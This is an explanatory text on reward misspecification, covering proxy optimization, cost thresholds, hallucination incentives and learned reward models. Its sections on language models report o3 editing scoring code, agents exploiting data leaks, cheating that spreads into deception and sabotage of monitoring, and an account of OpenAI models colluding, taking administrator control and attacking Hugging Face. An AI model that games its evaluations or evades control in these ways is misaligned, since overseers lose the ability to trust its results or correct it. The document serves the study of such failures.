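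| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Designers who checked the site midway would find that optimizing the proxy had helped. Moving resources to attributes that the site had neglected produces gains at first, but continuing to move them produces losses. The loss is modest in this example because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can keep getting worse.

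The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops optimizing and that resources are scarce enough to force a trade-off. If the robot could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain. Designers who revise the proxy often enough can also avoid the loss, under further assumptions about how the robot uses resources.

### Nine wrong proxies in four simulations

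Pan and colleagues tested whether the true reward falls when a more capable system optimizes a wrong proxy. In one task, the system controlled simulated self-driving cars among cars that imitated human drivers. In another, it tightened, relaxed or kept social-distancing rules during a simulated pandemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The other two tasks were flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. To vary capability, they trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest.

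| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
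| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this sharp fall a *phase transition*. One of the four misweightings and three of the four ontological faults lowered the true reward, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern.

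The clearest phase transition occurred in a task where cars from an on-ramp had to merge onto a highway and the proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp. This raised average speed, because cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down. It also raised average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

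In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. It kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness, which the true reward penalized as politically damaging.

The diabetes case showed no sudden change. Larger networks gave the patient more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but raised the expected cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

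Greater skill could also raise the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. However, some policies also earned a high proxy reward by using a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation ran on.

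Pan and colleagues varied three other aspects of capability. In Riverraid, where the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it with this proxy. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the pandemic simulation, more testing for infections gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy reward.

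A developer who checks beforehand that the proxy and the true reward are correlated still cannot tell whether they will agree after training has found a very different policy, because the check compares runs of a single policy. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it positive in most cases, including some in which training lowered the true reward. The correlation was weaker for trained policies than for those from the first 1 percent of training, but still high.

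Sudden changes also make it hard to know when to stop optimizing. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance how far a proxy can be optimized before it fails, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore limit optimization. The four phase transitions support the claim that the failure point is hard to predict. Maier and colleagues also think it plausible that strong optimization will, by default, raise the proxy at the expense of the true reward. The evidence for this is weaker, since four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew.

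Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy that came from a small or medium-sized network and performed acceptably. The detector ran an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the two policies' action probabilities in the same situation. A large difference counted as a warning. One of the researchers had labelled 38 of the 74 traffic and pandemic policies in the test set as problematic.

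Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. One detector, which averaged a policy's differences from the trusted policy over a run, scored 88.9 percent on one set of traffic policies but only 45.2 percent on the pandemic policies. Another, which used the range of the differences, scored 88.1 percent on the pandemic policies but 57.1 percent on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. Each of the three detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five sets. Detection is difficult partly because a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better.

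### Cheating by language models

Language models now do long tasks on computers, such as writing and testing software, and a program often scores the result. The model can then raise its score by interfering with the scoring instead of doing the work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this behavior in tests of OpenAI's o3 and other models. In some runs, o3 changed the code that measured its performance. In others, it found and submitted an answer that the scoring program had stored.

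METR detected reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of these tasks. This was possibly because o3 could see the entire scoring function on the research tasks, though they may also have been harder. METR's tests did not train the model, so cheating on them earned no reward. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned reward.

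To test whether reinforcement learning is linked to exploits, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models that DeepSeek had built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which mainly learned from examples after its initial training, used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Because all of the training after the shared base differed, the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. But Thaman also found that, among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates.

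All 13 models Thaman tested used exploits more often when the tasks became harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. The harder tasks had the same shortcuts available, but a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. This fits the idea that models take shortcuts when that is easier than solving the task honestly, although the individual increases for models that started near zero are too small to be statistically significant.

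*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) reported much higher rates on tasks where the shortcut lay in the data. The agents had to build models that predicted values in a table, and they could see their score on a public test set. In one task, records from the same source, such as a single user, appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of learning a general pattern. This gave a high public score but was useless on a hidden test set that contained only new users.

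Two AI judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In a task where the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn, the rate across all agents was 16.3 percent.

Such percentages depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, while its successor, Opus 4.6, had the highest rate in the tests by Prasad and colleagues. The two benchmarks offer different shortcuts and define cheating differently, so these results do not show that the newer model cheats more. In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues asked the agents to optimize the public score. Using repeated users to raise that score may be bad science, but it arguably follows the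 instructions. In the other half, they warned the agents against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54 percent.

### Knowing what was meant

A human driver whose employer asked for a high average speed would understand the purpose of the request and would not park on an on-ramp to let other cars go faster. One might expect a sufficiently capable AI system to understand it too. Ignorance is a good explanation for the boat's behavior in CoastRunners because, as METR points out, the system had no general knowledge of what a race was or how people meant the game to work.

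Misunderstanding the user's intention is a poor explanation for o3's cheating. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating did match the intention. METR also changed the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. According to figures that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, 70 percent when told not to reward hack, and 95 percent when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences between the versions mean little, but cheating was common in all of them.

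A model's answer after a run doesn't prove that it recognized the problem while it was working. Prasad and colleagues therefore had an AI judge look for signs of recognition in the records of runs that both other judges had classed as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in at least 88 percent of these runs. Thaman's results are more ambiguous because, although 72 percent of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, the models often presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time.

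A model can know what the developer intended without being rewarded for doing it. If two actions receive the same score, training does not favor the intended one, even if the model can tell them apart. If the unintended action scores higher, training makes it more frequent. A better understanding of the task may then help the model find where the score and the intention differ.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty; in the other's, these preferences are reversed. They then tested whether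 each copy would keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task.

The version from late in training broke the promise less often when the leaders preferred a finished task, whereas a model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken it more often. Its rate was 87 percent when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion and 9 percent when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the rates were 40 and 24 percent.

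Both copies of the earlier version broke the promise less often after they were given the documents, so the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. But a general effect cannot explain the gap between the two copies. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests that used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model's choices increasingly favored the grader over users, the company's leaders and a fictional EU law. When the documents put these other authorities in conflict with one another, its choices changed much less. The results come from coding tasks and models without safety training, so they may not apply to released products.

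A model's understanding can still help if training has also rewarded it for following instructions. In tests by Prasad and colleagues, a warning against shortcuts reduced GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero compares three studies. Two found that more capable models generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and the third found that they cheat less.

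### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may behave differently on others. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the behaviour of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferences before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

According to Rogero, Anthropic researchers found in November 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack in coding tasks from the company's own training also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Thaman notes that the behaviour appeared in some of Anthropic's evaluations and that certain countermeasures reduced it.

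Wang and colleagues suggest that a model which repeatedly profits from cheating learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. It can then apply the same strategy wherever someone is judging its work. One of Anthropic's countermeasures fits this explanation. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, its other misconduct became less common, perhaps because it was no longer learning to act against its instructions.

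Rogero also describes a case outside a controlled experiment. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked their access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them. Rogero argues that training reinforced this behaviour because the models were still being trained while their exploits were succeeding. This is plausible, but nobody can tell how much of the behaviour came from that reinforcement without comparing them with similar models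 trained on a system they could not exploit.

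## How wrong payoffs produce wrong identifications

A guard system at a gate calls for an armed response when p, its estimate of the probability that a visitor is an intruder, is high enough. If the penalties in its reward function are wrong, it will misidentify people even when p is perfectly accurate.

### From penalties to a threshold

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed intruder. A call for an armed response is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Letting the visitor pass has an expected cost of pM. Calling is therefore better when

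(1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as p > F/(F + M)

With the developer's true penalties of 9 and 1, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. With the written penalties of 1 and 1, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. For any visitor whose p is between 0.5 and 0.9, the best policy under the written reward calls an armed team when the developer would want it to let the visitor pass.

Suppose 100 visitors arrive, each with a p of 0.7, and 70 of them are in fact intruders.

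| Policy | False alarms | Missed intruders | Cost under written reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for all 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 270 |
| Let all 100 pass | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Under the written reward, the best policy is to call for everyone, even though the true cost of doing so is almost four times that of letting everyone pass. The estimate of p was correct throughout, so a developer who tried to fix the 30 false alarms by changing it would be working on the wrong part of the system.

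A sharper camera could still help by separating the visitors into clearer cases. If it gave 60 of them a p of 0.95 and the other 40 a p of 0.325, both thresholds would lead to the same decisions, and the true cost would fall to 40. The wrong penalties lead to worse decisions only for visitors whose p lies between the two thresholds.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version of the rule, which also allows for gains and losses from correct decisions. Elkan points out that it can be best to act as if one class is true when another is more probable, as when the guard system lets a probable intruder pass. In one of his examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount to a fraudster or earns 2 percent from an honest customer. The bank should then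 refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40 percent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 percent. A reward function with one fixed penalty for every missed fraud would set the wrong threshold for most payments.

Some mistakes in the payoffs are harmless. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a cost of 1 for rejecting someone who would have repaid, 5 for lending to someone who defaults, and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan objects that a rejection has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so every rejection should count as 0 and a repaid loan as a gain of 1. But under both sets of payoffs, lending is the better choice when the probability of repayment is above 5/6. The original costs misstate the bank's profits without changing its best decisions, so they are not misspecified in the sense used here.

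Elkan recommends training a classifier to estimate probabilities and applying the error penalties afterwards. A developer who discovers a wrong penalty can then correct it by changing one number. If reinforcement learning has produced a policy that outputs only "call" or "let pass", the threshold is implicit in the network's weights, and correcting the penalty usually requires retraining.

### Declining to answer

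Suppose the guard system can also ask a human guard to check the visitor's identity, which always reveals the truth and carries a penalty of 0.5. Checking all 100 visitors gives a total penalty of 50, less than either of the other policies. Under the true penalties, checking is the best action whenever p is between 0.5 and about 0.94. Under the written penalties, acting on the more likely possibility gives a penalty of at most 0.5 on average, so checking is never better and the developer's mistake also removes the system's incentive to ask for help.

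Exams have the same structure. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses W points, and p is now the probability that the answer is right, answering earns p − (1 − p)W on average. This is better than the 0 points for "I don't know" when

p > W/(1 + W)

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 50 percent. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 percent. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies this scoring to the training of language models and suggests matching the penalty to the use. A penalty of 1 might suit help with homework, while a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis would make answering worthwhile only above 99 percent.

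### Why language models guess

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible but false statement, such as an invented date or court case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation has two parts, and only the second involves rewards. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a birthday it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model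 should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthdays.

Developers then refine the model, which could teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such admissions. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected score than abstaining. The tenth offered partial credit, but its scale could still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer containing false statements.

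OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last two columns below show points per 100 questions with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
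| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in every question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Without a stated threshold, a model has no information about whether a question calls for caution or a best guess. They want this change in the main benchmarks because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the prominent rankings reward guessing.

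Benchmarks may cause hallucinations indirectly, by influencing which models developers build and release, but they are not reward functions, and OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument applies more directly when the training reward itself only checks whether an answer is right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning have used this kind of reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during such training. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence got worse even as its reasoning became more accurate.

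### Objections to the incentive explanation

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that a language model guesses because training rewards guessing. On this view, the model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. It only computes the next piece of text, so incentives can change the style of what it generates but cannot stop it from generating. This is a fair warning against picturing the model as deliberately weighing rewards, but the incentive explanation doesn't require it to do so. "I don't know" is also a piece of text, and training can make it more or less likely, as the abstention rates of 52 and 1 percent suggest, although rewarding abstention cannot supply the missing fact.

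Another objection is that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use for most questions. In practice, a developer must give up some correct answers to avoid each wrong one, and how many again depends on the penalties.

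Penalties can also interfere with learning. A common training method samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gets hard questions right one time in five, and the rewards are 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes "I don't know" more frequent. Once every sampled response to a question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning from that question, even if practice would have enabled it to find the answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this *abstention collapse*. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of the problem as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

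The problem resembles that of a self-driving car that learns to stay parked because its reward function penalizes crashes severely. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how often the model's attempts at the same question succeed. Abstaining earns a full point when every attempt fails and nothing when half of them succeed.

Naboulsi (2026) tested the incentive explanation directly in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering predictions before any model answered a question. The 900 questions covered law, science and medicine, and the 12 models came from successive stages of training. Models fresh from pretraining fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for models trained further. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the later models than in the early ones.

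Both results fit the incentive explanation, but a more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi expected the rise to be greatest on the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not, either in the original 12 models or after adding three more. The later models may simply be better at following instructions, including instructions to supply citations. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

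### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues did change the reward during training, although they measured confidence and not fabricated citations. Their models always answer but also state a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

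If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (c − p)²

The second term disappears when c equals p, so the model earns most by stating its confidence accurately. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right. If a guess has a 30 percent chance of being right, the model earns an average of −0.27 by stating a confidence of 0.9 and 0.09 by stating 0.3.

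Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking* and found it in experiments on practical datasets. Some other confidence scores have the same fault even when combined with the point for correctness. With the logarithmic score, for example, an honest answer with an even chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

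Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have to answer from incomplete evidence. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. To measure calibration error, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

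| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. The correctness reward alone also improved calibration on HotpotQA compared with the untrained model, probably because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. It made calibration worse on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed. In a similar experiment on mathematics, adding the term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.9 percent without the term and 72.7 percent with it.

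Most of the improvement came from the new reward, not from the instructions to reason about uncertainty that accompanied it. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained only for correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the instructions.

An accurate confidence is more flexible than a fixed penalty for wrong answers. A doctor can ignore every answer with confidence below 0.99 while a student using the same model accepts anything above 0.5. But an average gap of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar questions is still too large for such thresholds to be reliable. The trained models also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that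 training can reinforce only the confidence values that the model already produces. If the model states 0.95 for nearly everything, it will rarely produce the 0.3 that would have received a higher reward.

### Boxes around absent objects

In one image-recognition case, the false-alarm penalty was missing altogether. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to draw a labelled box around each object from a given list that it finds in a picture. The list always included some objects that were not in the picture. The reward was *mean average precision*, a standard score for this task, but the official program for calculating it ignored every category that did not appear in the picture.

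A box around an absent object therefore carried no penalty. With F at 0, the threshold F/(F + M) is 0, so reporting every object on the list maximizes the expected reward. The model learned to produce very long lists of boxes, many of them duplicates. Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by the number of real objects divided by the number of boxes whenever there were more boxes than objects. A model that drew six boxes for two dogs would keep a third of its reward.

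Each version was tested on pictures with a list of 80 categories, so boxes for absent objects now counted as errors. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects the model finds.

| Training reward | Mean average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.2 | 56.1% | 33.8% |
| Standard score | 11.8 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| Score reduced for surplus boxes | 21.1 | 67.3% | 43.8% |

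Training on the faulty reward made the model worse than no training. It drew more false boxes without finding more objects. The corrected reward improved all three measures, although the size of the precision gain is uncertain because the paper's text gives the final figure as 57.6 percent. With larger models, recall rose much less than precision. Shen and colleagues think this is because the penalty made the models more cautious.

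Later work has used other remedies. *TARS* (2026) adds up the overlap between boxes and objects and divides the total by the number of boxes or the number of objects, whichever is larger. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same kind of division and matches each object with at most one box, so that near-identical boxes cannot all count towards the reward. A small gap remains when the model draws fewer boxes than there are objects. If a picture contains four dogs and the model has found three, a fourth box in the wrong place leaves the divisor at four and does not lower the reward.

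A low threshold can also be deliberate. Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, trained a model to find hundreds of objects in crowded pictures, where its usual fault was to miss them. Their reward was

R = −(missed objects + 0.3 × false boxes)

With F at 0.3 and M at 1, drawing a box has a higher expected reward than not drawing one when the probability that the box is correct exceeds 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Heavier penalties for false boxes worked less well. On a benchmark of crowded scenes, the model scored 73.9 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 37.4 for another model about five times its size. A threshold of 0.23 is reasonable for counting people in a crowd but dangerously low for deciding whether to call an armed response.

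Chaybouti and colleagues also found a false-alarm problem that no choice of penalties would have solved. Before drawing any boxes, their model produces a marker indicating whether the object is present. They trained the model only on pictures that contained the object, so the marker for "found" was always right and ordinary training kept reinforcing it. The model gradually lost the ability to recognize when an object was absent. They prevented this by excluding the marker from the reward-based updates.

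### Larger rewards for rare categories

Developers sometimes change the payoffs because one category is rare. If only one scan in a thousand shows a tumour, a classifier can be 99.9 percent accurate without finding any. Lin, Chen and Qi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, gave a system 1 point for classifying a rare example correctly and −1 for misclassifying one, but only λ or −λ for a common example. They got the best results when λ equalled the ratio of rare to common examples.

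This works because of the threshold it sets for calling a case rare. Apart from any effect on later rewards, calling a case rare earns a higher expected reward than calling it common when its probability of being rare exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With one rare example for every 100 common ones, λ is 0.01 and the threshold is 1/101, which is also the share of rare examples in the training data. The system therefore reports the rare category whenever a case seems more likely to be rare than the average training example.

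In one test, the training data contained 250 positive film reviews and 12,000 negative ones. Lin and colleagues measured success by the *G-mean*, which multiplies the share of rare cases recognized by the share of common cases recognized and takes the square root. An ordinary network scored 0.034 because it recognized hardly any positive reviews, while the system with weighted rewards scored 0.682. The best of the other methods they tried, which included changing the mix of training examples, scored 0.559. But weighted rewards did slightly worse on a set of pictures in which cars were very rare, scoring 0.890 compared with 0.901 for an ordinary network whose threshold was adjusted after training.

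A high G-mean does not show that the payoffs are right, because it weights both categories equally regardless of the penalty for each kind of error. Suppose 10,000 people come to the gate and 100 are intruders. A system that recognizes 95 percent of each group has a G-mean of 0.95, but it sends an armed team to 495 harmless people and misses 5 intruders. Under the developer's true penalties, these errors total 4,460, compared with 100 for letting everyone pass.

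The reason for a larger reward matters too. *Omni-Fake* (2026) trains a system to classify media as real, fully synthetic or tampered with, and gives the largest reward for correctly identifying tampering because it is usually harder to see. If that reward were 2 and the others 1, a system deciding whether a picture was real or tampered with would maximize its expected reward by choosing "tampered" whenever the probability of tampering was above one-third. A category's difficulty may justify giving the system more practice at it, but it does not make a false accusation of tampering less harmful.

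## When the reward is learned from human judgements

People can often recognize a good backflip or a helpful answer without being able to define one. For such tasks, developers collect people's judgements and train a reward model to predict them. Developers then do not have to write a formula for the reward, but faults in the judgements, or in the choice of cases to judge, can carry over into it.

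### From choices to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players this way. A person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far, while reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. These processes run at the same time, so people keep judging the policy's latest behaviour.

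To turn choices into numbers, the method uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which resembles the rating system in chess. Let r̂(A) be the total reward that the reward model gives to clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r̂(A) / (e^r̂(A) + e^r̂(B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. If A has 2 points and B has 1, the model predicts that people choose A 73 percent of the time. Training minimizes the average of −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 percent. Without this assumption, one mistaken answer on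 an easy comparison could change the reward model a lot.

Learning a reward from human comparisons can work well. With 700 comparisons per task, this method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

For a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. In the usual next step, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage.

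Suppose the developer of the guard system had people compare recordings of its decisions, and nearly all the intruders in the recordings wore hoods. Even if the judges made no mistakes, the reward model could learn to give points for calling an armed team whenever the visitor wears a hood. A policy trained on this reward would call a team for hooded delivery drivers, however low its estimate of p, and would earn reward for these false positives because of a gap in the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar fault in a language model's reward model, which had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

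### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues studied how a reward model can predict choices accurately and still produce bad behaviour. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a formula for the true reward, which the researchers used to train an expert policy. They then recorded 324 attempts in which the expert took random actions between 0 and 100 percent of the time. They paired every attempt with every other, making 52,326 pairs, and labelled the attempt with the higher true reward in each pair as better, so the labels in this experiment contained no human error.

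They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward. Test accuracy in the table is the share of 1,770 new comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
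| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training cannot explain the gap, because the worse policies scored higher under the learned reward. In the feeding task, the learned reward was 277 points for the policy trained on it and 124 for the far better policy trained on the true reward.

The feeding robot's reward model had learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction rather than bringing it closer to the mouth. In the recorded attempts, the spoon usually approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in the same direction usually brought it closer. In a simplified version, let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, with the mouth at 0, negative numbers in front of it and positive numbers behind it. The true reward is −|x|, but the learned reward is x.

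| Spoon position | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | 20 |

The two rewards agree perfectly in front of the face, where nearly all the test cases lie. Training then leads the policy to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, where the rewards disagree.

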